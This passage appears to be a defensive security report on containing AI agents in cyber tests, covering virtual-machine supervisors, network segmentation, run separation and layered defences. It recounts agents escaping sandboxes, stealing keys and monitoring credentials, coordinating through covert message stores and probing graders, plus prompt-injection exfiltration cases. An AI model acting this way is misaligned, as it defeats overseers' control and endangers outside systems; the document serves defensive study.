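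These slowdowns had less effect on complete tasks. In 12 everyday assistant tasks, with six runs of each, the average time rose 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The work on the machine took 33% longer, but waiting for the model took up more than 70% of the total time. Part of the local increase was chance, because the agents took slightly more steps with Airlock, but each step still required 28% more local time. The log added another 4% to the total, mostly because each new HTTPS connection had to wait about a quarter of a second.

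The overhead may be larger in a cyber test, where an agent may spend more of its time compiling and running programs. Abdollahi and colleagues expect the overhead to be lower on real hardware.

Running the supervisor separately also takes resources. In the measurements, its machine used one of the three processor cores and a third of the memory. A developer with thousands of agents could give each its own supervisor, but would need these extra resources for every agent. Sharing a supervisor among several agents would use fewer resources, but a single takeover of it would remove the checks on all of them.

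### Requests that the boundary lets through

An execution boundary controls how the agent's code reaches the host, but not what the agent requests from the services it may contact. Putting each of OpenAI's agents in its own virtual machine would not have changed the requests they sent to the package mirror in July, or fixed the mirror's flaws.

Airlock does more than a plain virtual machine because its supervisor checks the destination and type of each request. A policy that allowed only downloads might have prevented agents from leaving notes on the mirror. But the supervisor cannot check whether a permitted request has a legitimate purpose. If the service that receives the request has an unknown flaw, the agent can attack that service without leaving its virtual machine.

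## Network segmentation and what an agent can reach through other services

Every service that an agent is allowed to contact has its own network connections, as OpenAI's package mirror did, so a list of the destinations open to a sandbox understates what the agent could reach. Network segmentation can limit this reach, but only if it restricts the services' connections as well as the sandbox's.

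### From one perimeter to many segments

A firewall passes or refuses network traffic according to a set of rules. Organisations have traditionally relied on one at the perimeter, between their own network and the internet. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, explains that this is not enough because attackers who get past the perimeter can move unhindered from one internal machine to the next, which security engineers call lateral movement. A perimeter firewall checks only the traffic that crosses the perimeter, so it does not check a request from a container to a mirror on the same network.

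Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where staff screen passengers once at the checkpoint and then trust everyone in the boarding area. The checkpoint cannot enforce rules beyond its own location, so the area behind it should be as small as possible. An agent under test starts inside the trusted area because its developer puts it there.

Monitoring can also miss malicious activity that comes through trusted services. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent product whose developers relied on the monitoring already in place for their other software. That monitoring did not flag the agent's malicious activity because it came from trusted internal services rather than outside addresses.

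CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, calls the zones of a divided network "segments". Each segment usually groups related resources, and a control at its boundary restricts what may enter or leave. Macrosegmentation uses large segments, for example to separate software under development from software in use. Microsegmentation makes segments as small as practical. In a traditional network, all of a data centre's servers might share one segment, and any compromised laptop could perhaps reach all of them. With microsegmentation, each server can contact only the servers it needs for its job.

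Both guides recommend denying access by default. CISA contrasts "allow by default", which trusts a request because of where it comes from, with "deny by default", which requires explicit permission. A default-deny firewall refuses every connection that no rule permits. The alternative is to list the forbidden destinations and permit the rest, but then the defender has to think of every dangerous destination in advance. Forgetting one gives the agent a new route that nobody may notice, whereas forgetting an entry on an allowlist makes a task fail and a researcher complains.

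### The reachable set and how to compute it

The reachable set is everything an agent could contact if it took over each service it can already contact, and so on in turn. To compute it, a defender draws every component as a point and adds an arrow from one component to another wherever the first can open a connection to the second. The reachable set R of a sandbox is then the smallest set that meets two conditions:

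- R contains everything the sandbox can contact directly.
- If R contains a component, it also contains everything that component can contact.

A sandboxed agent can reach some systems directly and others through the services it contacts. Mathematicians call the full set of these systems a closure, because nothing in it can contact anything outside it. Testers can compute it by starting with the sandbox's direct contacts, adding everything those systems can contact, and repeating until a round adds nothing new.

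Suppose a sandbox is allowed to contact a package mirror and a log collector, which stores records of each run. The mirror is allowed to contact the internet, and the collector is allowed to contact the scheduler, the program that decides which machine each run starts on.

| Component | May contact at first | May contact after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Package mirror, log collector | Package mirror, log collector |
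| Package mirror | Internet | Nothing |
| Log collector | Scheduler | Nothing |

R starts with the sandbox's direct contacts, the mirror and the collector. The next round adds the internet through the mirror and the scheduler through the collector. The round after that adds nothing if the scheduler has no further connections and the whole internet counts as one point. R then has four members, even though the sandbox's firewall permits only two destinations and has no mistakes in it.

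The fix removes the outbound connections from the mirror and the collector. R then contains only those two services, although the sandbox's own firewall rules have not changed.

A scheduler can usually contact every machine on which it starts runs. Adding arrows from the scheduler to those machines would put every other sandbox into R, along with whatever those sandboxes may contact. Cutting the single connection from the collector to the scheduler would remove them all. A defender with limited time should look for connections like this one, on which a large part of R depends.

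R is a worst case in which the agent can take over every service it reaches. Usually it can't, but after the takeover of OpenAI's mirror, a developer has little basis for treating any particular service as an exception. OpenAI now designs its research network on the assumption that an agent may compromise any single workload, service or machine, including through new vulnerabilities.

The result is unreliable if the map is incomplete, and one easy mistake is to draw arrows only for connections that the agent's side opens. Suppose the log collector fetches the logs itself, so the sandbox cannot open a connection to it. The agent's data still reach the collector, and a flaw in the program that reads them could give the agent control of that program. A cautious map therefore has an arrow to everything that processes data from the agent, whichever side opens the connection.

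The map also needs to include channels that people don't usually think of as network access. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes security testers attacking agents that people use through a chat window. Egress controls stopped the testers from sending stolen credentials directly out over the network, but they still got the credentials by persuading the agent to print them in the chat. In a cyber test, the corresponding channel runs through the harness, which reads everything the agent writes.

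### What an entry on an allowlist permits

People who write an allowlist usually ask which destinations a program needs and what data could leave through each. GitLab, whose platform runs automated software builds, argues in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) that the July incident showed these questions are not enough. The package mirror had flaws and an internet connection, so allowing access to it also let any agent able to take it over use its connections.

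An agent may not need to take over a service to misuse it, because an allowlist entry permits every function that the destination offers. Anthropic learned this from Claude Cowork, an assistant that works on a folder of the user's files from inside a virtual machine. The allowlist had to include the address of Anthropic's API, because the product cannot work without it. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a file planted in the folder could make Claude send the user's other files to a stranger's account at that same address. The egress control allowed the transfer because the destination was on the allowlist.

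Every component had worked as designed, but allowing the address had also allowed uploads to anyone's Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and now describes it as a grant of capabilities.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy, a program that relays traffic and can inspect it. The proxy checks each request to the interface, rather than allowing everything sent to that address, and passes it only if it carries the session token issued to that virtual machine. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the caller.

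The proxy sits inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's. That may be enough when the danger is an otherwise well-behaved model misled by a planted file. But an agent in a cyber test might take over its virtual machine and remove a filter that runs there. Anthropic's design allows for this in part, since two of the six main isolation mechanisms around Cowork's virtual machine operate outside its kernel and would survive such a takeover. For a cyber test, the token check should also run outside the virtual machine. A supervisor in a separate machine, as in Airlock, can also identify the source of a request if the supervisor serves only one agent.

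Anthropic also notes that the part that failed in this case was the allowlist proxy it had written itself, while the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp had been dependable across its products. Attackers have tested those widely used tools for years, whereas a new proxy has been checked only by its developers. This is a good reason to inspect home-made parts first, but widely used products can fail too, as the commercial mirror at OpenAI did.

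An earlier case at OpenAI involved its web cache instead of the mirror. On 26 May, agents in a research workload could use the cache to reach Hugging Face, which hosts its users' programs as well as their datasets. The agents set up a small relay there using access tokens that other people had exposed in public, and five minutes later one of them sent a web search through the relay. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. The case shows how much one permitted site can add to R. If a site runs its users' code and that code can contact the internet, anyone who can get an account there can too.

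A sandbox may allow some connections even when its allowlist is empty. GitLab's instructions for its agent platform list four destinations that the sandbox always allows: the sandbox's own machine, the host that runs the container, the customer's GitLab server and the service that directs the agents. A defender has to include all four when mapping what an agent can reach, before adding any entries to the allowlist.

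### Design rules for shared services

The safest way to supply packages is to copy them in before the run. Staff download and check the packages, then build them into the container or load them onto a mirror with no outward connection. The agent can then use tools such as a debugger without having a live route to the outside. GitLab offers a similar container image that needs no internet access while the agent works, and customers add any extra packages to it in advance. The machine that downloads the packages should send files to the mirror and accept nothing back, because otherwise it becomes another possible route out for the agent. NVIDIA also recommends blocking installations from arbitrary web addresses, since installing a package can run whatever code its author put in it.

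Some services have to fetch things during a run, and the defender should limit the outbound connections of those services. GitLab recommends that a package proxy be able to contact only the registries it serves, so that an agent that takes over the proxy can reach those registries but not the rest of the internet. This is weaker than having no connection, because a registry is still a public site where people can publish. OpenAI has since chosen a stricter rule for its high-risk workloads. Technical controls block them from reaching the internet directly or through another service, and they can get internet content only from a service that supplies cached copies. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research workloads may fetch live pages through that service.

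Shared services should also offer only the functions that the runs use. A sandbox that downloads packages does not need to change the package mirror's configuration, create accounts on it or renew access tokens. If a gateway in front of the mirror blocks these requests, the agent cannot exploit flaws in those functions, including undiscovered ones. The gateway should be a separate component, because an agent that compromised the mirror could change any restrictions set inside it. The agent may still be able to exploit flaws in the download function.

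GitLab's standard is that the owner of any internal service that untrusted code can contact should protect it as though it were exposed to the open internet. Internal services often lack that protection because their designers expected only colleagues to use them.

The network rules have to operate outside the workload. CISA lists several places to enforce segmentation, including software on the protected computer. That option suits a laptop that its owner takes home, but it is a poor choice for a sandbox where the agent may take over the operating system. NVIDIA recommends default-deny at every network boundary the agent touches, using controls that the agent cannot access.

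The model's own judgement cannot replace such controls. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, a task with a hidden instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction had come from the legitimate user, so the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the environment could have prevented the loss, by blocking the outgoing request whatever its purpose and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

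A workload must not be able to change its own network boundary either. The settings that define a boundary are often stored in files that an agent can edit. GitLab's platform reads a project's network settings only from the project's main branch, so an agent's edits to its working copy have no effect until somebody merges them. However, GitLab also lets a project define a set-up script that runs before the sandbox takes effect and has access to the user's tokens. GitLab therefore advises projects to require a security reviewer's approval for any change to the script.

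Claude Code had a similar problem at start-up. It used to read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project, so a stranger's settings could take effect first. Anthropic now delays reading them until the user has agreed. For a cyber test, the equivalent is to apply the network rules before the sandbox reads anything an agent could have written.

OpenAI also bars the supporting services from changing boundaries. If an agent compromises a mirror, the mirror should be no more able than the agent to open a new outbound path. Network gateways and independent firewalls now enforce these restrictions.

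Finally, the rules have to cover name lookups as well as ordinary connections. Before a program contacts a site by name, it queries a name server for the site's numerical address, and the name server may forward the query to other servers around the world. The query can therefore carry information out of the network, even if the firewall refuses every connection that follows. An internal name server that answers only for permitted names and forwards nothing prevents this.

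Cloud control interfaces need the same attention. Companies use them to manage rented computers, and anyone with the right credentials can start machines, connect networks or rewrite firewall rules. If a sandbox or one of its services can reach that interface and obtain such credentials, an agent could change every other rule on the map. OpenAI lists cloud infrastructure and private network links among the alternative paths it intends to limit with its new restrictions.

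### Why the size of the set matters more when an agent iterates

A limit on the number of attempts an intruder can make gives a large network some protection. If an intruder has time for 100 attempts, each with the same small chance of success, having ten targets instead of two makes little difference to the chance of a break-in, because the intruder only spreads the same 100 attempts across more targets.

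Thousands of persistent agents have no such limit. They can give every service as much attention as it takes, so whether they compromise it depends on whether it has a flaw they can find. If each service has a 10% chance of being compromised (an invented figure) and the services are independent, the formula for many runs gives a 19% chance that at least one of two services is compromised, and 65% for ten. Services that share software also share its flaws, so the real figures would differ, but each additional service still brings its own code and settings for the agents to work on.

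The formula counts only the services that the agent can contact from the start, but each service it compromises gives it new targets. In the worked example, an agent that takes over the log collector can then attack the scheduler, again with unlimited attempts. The services in R that nothing in the sandbox can contact at first therefore matter too.

Anthropic has published figures on how repeated attempts add up, though for attacks on a model rather than a network service. On a benchmark of planted instructions meant to mislead models, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% with 100 attempts that adapted to earlier results. More attempts raised the success rate, but the figures do not show that adapting helped, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would have a nearly 10% chance of at least one success.

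A small set of services is also easier to defend. CISA calls the part of a network that a segment protects its "protect surface", and argues that small, well-defined surfaces are easier to manage and allow rules that fit the particular risk. A security team can examine two services closely, remove what nobody uses and learn what their normal traffic looks like, but it could hardly do the same for forty.

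Restricting egress also makes an intruder's work harder. When NVIDIA's testers faced well-enforced limits, they could not connect to the agent's environment directly and had to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their results less reliable. The testers were people trying to misuse someone else's agent, so the delay may be smaller for an agent already working inside the sandbox.

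### Maintenance and the needs of research

CISA acknowledges that fine-grained network segments are hard to develop, deploy and maintain, while coarse ones are easier to manage but leave more room for lateral movement. Rose and colleagues say simple firewalls can provide some segmentation, but call them a very poor choice because of the administration cost and the difficulty of adapting quickly.

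Complicated rules also lead to mistakes. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. It has separate allowlists for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with complex rules about which takes precedence. Users may loosen a protection without realising it. An audit can miss the error because the policy is valid, even though it doesn't match what the user intended.

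GitLab says its sandbox rules are easy to get wrong. If the sandbox cannot start, the job runs without it by default and leaves only a warning in the log. Administrators can now make such jobs fail instead, though GitLab cannot guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container images. A cyber test should always use the stricter setting, because losing a little time to a failed run is better than risking an unprotected run reaching someone else's server.

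The objection is weaker for test environments than for offices. Much of the difficulty CISA describes comes from travelling laptops, industrial equipment and old systems that nobody can modify. Developers create sandboxes automatically from a template and delete them after use, so one correct template can serve thousands of runs. Most of the design rules also remove connections instead of adding exceptions. For example, a mirror with no route to the internet needs one rule, which stays the same when researchers add a task.

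Research work fails when a needed package or page is missing. A careless restriction may also lead the agent to look for a way around it, as missing tools and connections apparently did in OpenAI's training runs.

CISA's phased method can prevent most of this. An organisation first records what a system contacts in normal operation, then tries the new rules in a permissive mode that reports violations without blocking them, and enforces the rules once the reports look right. Permissive mode would leave the network open to a capable agent, so the trial runs should use a scripted solution or a human tester, and the agent under test should start only after the rules are enforced.

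Tighter limits can reduce interruptions. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that denies network access by default and lets the agent write only in its workspace. Permission requests to the user fell by 84%, because the agent could act freely within those limits. Claude Code was doing ordinary coding tasks, and a cyber test may need more exceptions. CISA gives no figures for the staff time that segmentation takes, so a developer has to estimate it from its own tasks.

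Some tasks need the live internet, and segmentation cannot limit an agent working on them to a small set of systems. These tasks can still have their own segment and supporting services, so that an exception for one task does not expand what agents can reach in all the others.

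## Keeping test runs apart from one another

Test runs are separate when nothing one run does can affect or inform another, whether they run at the same time or months apart. A sandbox can keep runs separate without isolating them from the outside, or the reverse. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents left each other notes on the package mirror for two weeks before any of them is known to have reached the internet through it. OpenAI has traced the first file an agent wrote to the mirror back to 20 April.

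Runs can also affect one another through the open web. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a case that Anthropic found in BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for obscure facts. Some shopping sites automatically create a lasting public page for each search, so agents that searched these sites left traces of their guesses and of how they had broken down the problem. Later agents might find and use these traces, even if no agent meant to leave them.

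Separation also protects the test results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that testers give a model several attempts at each task because its behaviour varies. If answers can pass between attempts, a tester can't tell whether the model solved the task or copied the solution.

### Channels that join runs

**Shared credentials.** OpenAI gave each run its own container, but many of its research workloads logged in to the mirror with the same credential. The mirror therefore treated them as one user, and any run could read what another had written under that login.

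A secret shared by several test runs can link them in the same way. In July, an agent worked out that ExploitGym's flags probably all came from one formula with a default seed (the starting value for the calculation). Another agent confirmed this, and every agent that read their messages could then calculate its own flag. A secret random seed for each run would have prevented this.

**Writable caches and package stores.** A cache keeps what earlier users requested so that later users can get it faster. Even a read request can therefore leave a trace that other runs can see. As Greenblatt understands it, Artifactory's makers did not explicitly design it to hide one user's activity from another. In July, agents noticed other runs' package downloads before they had exchanged any messages.

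The agents then wrote messages in folder names, which required only the permissions needed to install packages. A folder name holds little text, but the agents split larger files into pieces and sent about 6,000 files this way. Limiting how much a run can write at once slows such a channel but doesn't close it.

If many runs start their containers from the same template, called an image, an agent that alters the image can put its own code into all of them. On 9 July, an OpenAI agent stored its own image in the mirror's cache under the name of a trusted test image. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had used it.

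**Shared hosts.** An agent that takes over a host can interfere with the other runs on it and leave files for later runs. The host may also hold credentials for other systems. On 19 July, agents used credentials from a compromised machine to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

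**Leftovers after a repair.** The mirror used a secret signing key to approve login tokens, so anyone with the key could make a valid administrator token. Agents stole this key on 13 July. On 19 July, a different model's agents regained administrator control using leftovers from earlier runs, including key material and code for forging tokens. These were in the mirror's cache, where anyone could read them without logging in. The earlier agents did not need to leave a working account or a running program behind, and deleting every suspicious account would not have helped, because anyone with the key could make new administrator tokens at any time.

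### The message store of July 2026

Greenblatt investigated the July message store with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They counted about 1,200 agents that used the store between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. In the store's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages.

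The count of 1,200 is fairly solid because it closely matches the result of a simple text search of the run records for the store's location. The figure of 700 is less certain because it depends on judging from very long records whether each agent had taken part. The investigators delegated most of that reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Sharing let the agents learn things they could not have learned in separate runs. For example, an agent normally can't study the grader, because its run ends when grading begins. Some agents therefore set up scripts to post reports on the grading to the message store after their runs had ended. One report included the beginning of the command that started the grader. An agent that set up such a script gained nothing from it and risked failing its own task, but other agents could use the information.

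Greenblatt believes even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved some of these results alone. However, nobody ran the same agents without a message store for comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. Mistakes also spread through the store. Some agents confidently predicted when their containers would next reset, and others changed their plans for resets that never came. The agents were also looking for a general method of fooling the grader, but they did not find one during the period under investigation.

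### What sharing adds to the 0.1% example

Suppose again that agents find a certain gap in 0.1% of runs. By the formula for many runs, the chance that at least one of 1,200 runs finds it is about 70%. Separating the runs limits how many agents can use the gap afterwards, though it doesn't reduce the chance of discovery. If the runs are separate, an average of 1.2 agents know about the gap. If all 1,200 agents read the same store, they all learn of the gap once one of them finds it, so the average number that know about it is 70% of 1,200, or about 840.

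Separation helps even more when an escape requires two gaps. If agents find each gap in 0.1% of runs, independently of the other, a separate run has a one in a million chance of finding both. Over 1,200 runs, the chance that any run does so is about 0.12%. With a shared store, one agent can find the first gap and another the second. Each gap has a 70% chance of being found at least once in 1,200 runs, so the chance that the group finds both is 0.70 × 0.70, or 49%, which is about 400 times as high as with separate runs.

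| How the 1,200 agents are arranged | Chance that anyone finds a given gap | Average number of agents that know it | Chance that some agent knows both gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 70% | 1.2 | 0.12% |
| 120 separate teams of ten | 70% | 12 | 1.2% |
| One shared store | 70% | 840 | 49% |

The real difference may be smaller. An agent that finds one gap may be more likely to find the second, which would raise the figure for separate runs. Agents also have to discover the store and read it in time. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI launched in July used the main store.

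### Remedies and their costs

The first remedy is to give each run its own credential, limited to what the task requires and cancelled when the run ends. Defenders can then trace each request to a particular run and stop that run without stopping the others. But separate credentials do not keep runs apart if the service still lets one run read what another has stored. OpenAI had stopped giving new workloads the shared credential by 6 July, yet agents were exchanging notes through the mirror again on 8 July. Each run therefore also needs either its own copy of the service or a view of it that hides what other runs have stored.

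The main drawback is the need for a system that can issue and cancel thousands of credentials. That system is a shared service, and an agent that took it over could grant itself any access. The sandbox should therefore have no connection to it. Instead, the software that starts the run can request the credential and pass it into the sandbox.

Copying packages and images in before a run also closes a channel between runs if the copies are read-only, because no run can change them for another. A cache that fetches packages on demand doesn't close this channel, because requests can leave traces that another run could detect. Each run still needs a place to write its results, which no run should be able to read. This approach takes preparation, since staff have to work out in advance what each task will need and update the files when the tasks change.

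To keep different runs' containers off the same host, the developer gives each run a new virtual machine and deletes it afterwards. An agent that breaks out of its container then finds no other run's files there and can't leave anything for the next run. The virtual machines usually still share a physical computer, so keeping runs apart also depends on the hypervisor stopping agents from escaping their virtual machines.

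Starting a new machine for each run adds proportionally more time to short runs than to long ones. If startup took a minute, it would add less than 2% to the 70-minute average attempt that Wang and colleagues measured with GPT-5.5. In training, where a developer may run huge numbers of short attempts, the same minute would add 50% to a two-minute attempt. Reusing machines would avoid this delay, but OpenAI's agents first learned to use improvised channels during training, so separation matters there too. A small virtual machine that starts in much less than a minute would reduce the incentive to reuse machines.

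After each run, the developer should also destroy whatever the run left outside its machine, such as cached files, temporary accounts and credentials. However, investigators may need some of this material as evidence. Greenblatt's team could reconstruct the July events partly because OpenAI had copied the message store, which held about 20 million files and folders. Investigators should copy such material to storage that no agent can reach and then wipe the original, so that the next agent can't find it.

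Rebuilding a compromised system is safer than cleaning it, because a rebuild also removes the intruder's changes that responders didn't find. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Missing one account could have let the agents back in. OpenAI also started a full rebuild of the affected cluster, its database and its storage.

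A rebuild has to start from copies that the agents could not have altered and replace every key and password that they could have read. It does not have to take long. On 5 July, OpenAI had a new mirror running within six hours of opening a security incident, although cyber tests did not resume until 7 July. But a rebuild restores any weakness in the original design, and the new mirror still let runs see each other's activity.

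### Tests that need several agents

Some tests have to let agents cooperate. If a group can do things that its members can't do alone, as Greenblatt believes happened in July, testing each agent separately will underestimate the danger. For these tests, the developer can treat each team as one run and separate it from every other team. Each team gets its own machines, credentials and storage, which the developer destroys together. In the 0.1% example, teams of ten raise the average number of agents that know about a gap from 1.2 to 12, which is still far below 840.

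The agents also need an official messaging channel, so that they have less reason to improvise one. OpenAI has a collaboration tool that lets a model start a few helper agents, divide the work among them and exchange messages with them. In a cyber test, the channel should connect only members of the same team, and software outside the agents' control should record every message and attach the sender's identity. In July, agents could post under each other's names, and one accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. The agents responded by signing some messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

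Giving agents an official collaboration tool won't necessarily stop them from looking for other channels. OpenAI believes that training with its tool taught models that working with other agents is useful, and that some then improvised channels when the tool was switched off. It now plans to train models to resist manipulation through unverified channels. This may make agents less likely to trust notes from unknown agents, but the developer still has to keep teams apart, because a single agent that doesn't behave as trained can leave a discovery where others will find it.

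## Defence in depth and the independence of its layers

Virtual machines, network segments and the separation of runs can each fail against an agent that finds unknown flaws. A developer who uses all of them is relying on them not to fail together. The risk that they will depends on what the layers have in common and on whether an agent that gets past one of them keeps its progress.

### Depth and redundancy

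Redundancy means having a spare. If a company runs two identical firewalls in a row and a hardware fault stops one from filtering, the other still blocks forbidden traffic. The spare adds little protection against an intruder, because an exploit that works on one firewall also works on the other. Defence in depth uses controls that fail for different reasons. For example, a hotel that guards its strongroom with a lock and a night porter still has the porter to stop a thief who can pick the lock.

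Controls add depth only if they protect against the same harm. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven layers that the security company puts around its own hacking agents. Four are nested: restrictions on the agent's process, a container with system-call filters, a virtual machine, and a network that denies connections by default. Two more check the agent's shell commands and its tool calls respectively. CrowdStrike acknowledges that these two don't back each other up, since a shell command never passes through the tool check. The last layer caps the agent's running time, spending and number of requests. An agent that uses the shell therefore faces five barriers and the caps, or fewer in experiments where CrowdStrike leaves some layers inactive.

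In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, spread across prevention, detection and mitigation. The spread helps because these kinds of control tend to fail in different ways. For example, a flaw or a wrong rule can let traffic through a firewall, while an alarm can go off without anyone recognising what it means.

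### The case for more than one layer

The argument for defence in depth against an agent that iterates has five steps:

1. Every control has some gap that an agent can find at some cost.
2. An agent that iterates pays this cost quickly and keeps what it finds.
3. Over enough runs, a developer should therefore expect any single control to fail.
4. A further control that fails for a different reason requires a fresh discovery.
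5. Independent layers therefore become more valuable as attempts become cheaper.

There is good evidence that even respected controls have gaps. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from the same ordinary virtual machine three times, finding a new way out after each round of updates.

The cost of finding gaps has also fallen. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, ran Anthropic's model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For less than $20,000 in total, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine, along with several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. On other systems, the model wrote exploits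 in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. At publication, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. A layer with every available update may therefore still contain flaws that somebody already knows.

The argument depends only on the claim that a developer usually can't show in advance that a particular control is beyond an agent's reach. The evidence doesn't prove that every control has a gap an agent can exploit. Mythos Preview also found a memory flaw in a hypervisor in real use, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

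The last step is doubtful. Having to find another weakness is a serious obstacle if the agent must start over after each failed attempt or is likely to be caught while searching, but a much smaller one if it can keep the access it already has and try again.

### When layers multiply and when they only add

Suppose a sandbox has three layers and an agent gets past any one of them in 1 attempt out of 100 (invented figures). If the agent has to get past all three in the same attempt, it succeeds once in 100 × 100 × 100, or 1,000,000, attempts. If it keeps its position after each success, it needs an average of 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in total. An agent that learns from its failures would need fewer than 300, because its chance of success would rise with practice.

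The table gives the chance that the agent gets all the way through within a certain number of attempts.

| Attempts | One layer | Three layers, progress lost after each attempt | Three layers, progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% | 8% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically certain | 63% | Practically certain |

An agent with only ten attempts almost never gets through three layers, whether or not it keeps its progress between attempts. With a thousand attempts, an agent that keeps its progress nearly always gets through, and the two extra layers only delay it briefly. If it loses its progress after each attempt, the extra layers stop it 99.9% of the time. More attempts therefore make extra layers more valuable only if something resets the agent's progress, and even then the benefit runs out as the number of attempts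 approaches a million.

OpenAI's claim that agents must "simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls" is too optimistic. In OpenAI's own timeline, agents got past its boundaries one at a time between 26 June and 19 July, and later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

A developer can erase an agent's progress by wiping everything between runs. In the example, if each run allows 100 attempts, an agent gets through all three layers in about 8% of runs, so it needs roughly 1,200 attempts on average. If each run allows only ten attempts, the average rises to about 88,000. A limit of ten is hardly practical for a test of exploit writing, but the developer can count attacks on the sandbox separately from attacks on the assigned target. The developer could then end a run after a handful of probes of the package mirror and still let the agent crash its target a thousand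 times.

Stopping agents can make layers multiply even if they keep all their progress. Let p be the chance that an attempt gets past a layer, and d the chance that the developer notices a failed attempt and stops the agent for good. The chance that the agent gets past the layer before this happens is:

P(pass one layer) = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 1% and d at 5%, this is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17%. The agent then gets past all three layers about 0.5% of the time, since 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.17 is about 0.005.

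The agent's chance of getting through all three layers depends heavily on d, the share of failed attempts the developer notices. The chance is about 13% if d is 1%, and about 0.01% if d is 20%. Raising d from 5% to 10% lowers the chance to about 0.08%, as does adding a fourth layer with d still at 5%. A developer with three decent layers and poor monitoring should probably improve the monitoring first.

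At a 0.5% chance, about one agent in 210 still gets through, so the developer should expect several successes among thousands of agents working separately. The risk is greater if the agents share what they learn, because a replacement then continues where the stopped agent left off. The group still needs only about 300 attempts, and the developer would stop about 15 agents on average before another got through. If the developer instead stops every run as soon as one agent is caught, the whole group has at most about a 0.5% chance of getting through, regardless of its size. However, a false alarm then also interrupts every test.

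### Common-cause failure

The calculations so far assume that the layers fail independently. A common-cause failure is one fault or event that defeats several layers at once. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much this matters, for example when a power station has two backup pumps that might both fail in the same flood. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting both components. If each fails with probability p, then:

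P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers failures from shared causes, and the squared term covers independent failures that coincide. If each of two layers fails 1% of the time and they share no causes, they fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from shared causes, they fail together about 0.11% of the time (0.1% + 0.0081%), or about eleven times as often.

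When layers share a cause of failure, removing that cause helps far more than adding another layer. A third layer open to the same cause only reduces the figure from 0.11% to 0.10%, whereas keeping two layers and cutting the shared part of their failures from a tenth to a hundredth reduces it to about 0.02%.

The model was developed for equipment that fails at random, whereas an agent chooses its attacks. If one stolen password opens two barriers, an agent looking for the easiest route will tend to use it. The share of failures with a common cause may therefore be much higher than records of past faults suggest. The model shows how shared causes limit the value of layers, but it can't be relied on to give an accurate probability of escape.

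Credentials were a common cause in OpenAI's incident. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for its cloud systems and used them to create public entry points that may have exposed part of the research environment to internet traffic. Axios reported that the secrets they could read that day also included the monitoring tool's sensor credentials. One chain of thefts therefore put both containment and detection at risk. A monitor that depends on the same stored secrets as the systems it watches is not an independent layer, and the multiplication in the example is no longer valid if an agent can switch the monitor off after getting past the first barrier.

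A shared kernel can have a similar effect. Also on 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take over its host machine, then moved through the connected systems.

CrowdStrike describes its seven layers as independent, but several seem to depend on one kernel. The containers, system-call filters and process restrictions all run inside the agent's virtual machine and rely on its kernel. CrowdStrike concedes that a kernel exploit could defeat the process restrictions and relies on the container and the virtual machine to stop it, but the same exploit would also defeat the container. The harness runs inside that virtual machine too, so the exploit could also disable the harness's command check. That leaves two good barriers, the virtual machine and the network controls. CrowdStrike says that none of its hacking agents has escaped so far, but this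 is the vendor's own account and doesn't include the number of runs.

People can also be a common cause of failure. An administrator who manages two firewalls can open both with the same mistaken rule. OpenAI's report warns that security gaps often come from human error, or from several apparently unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks.

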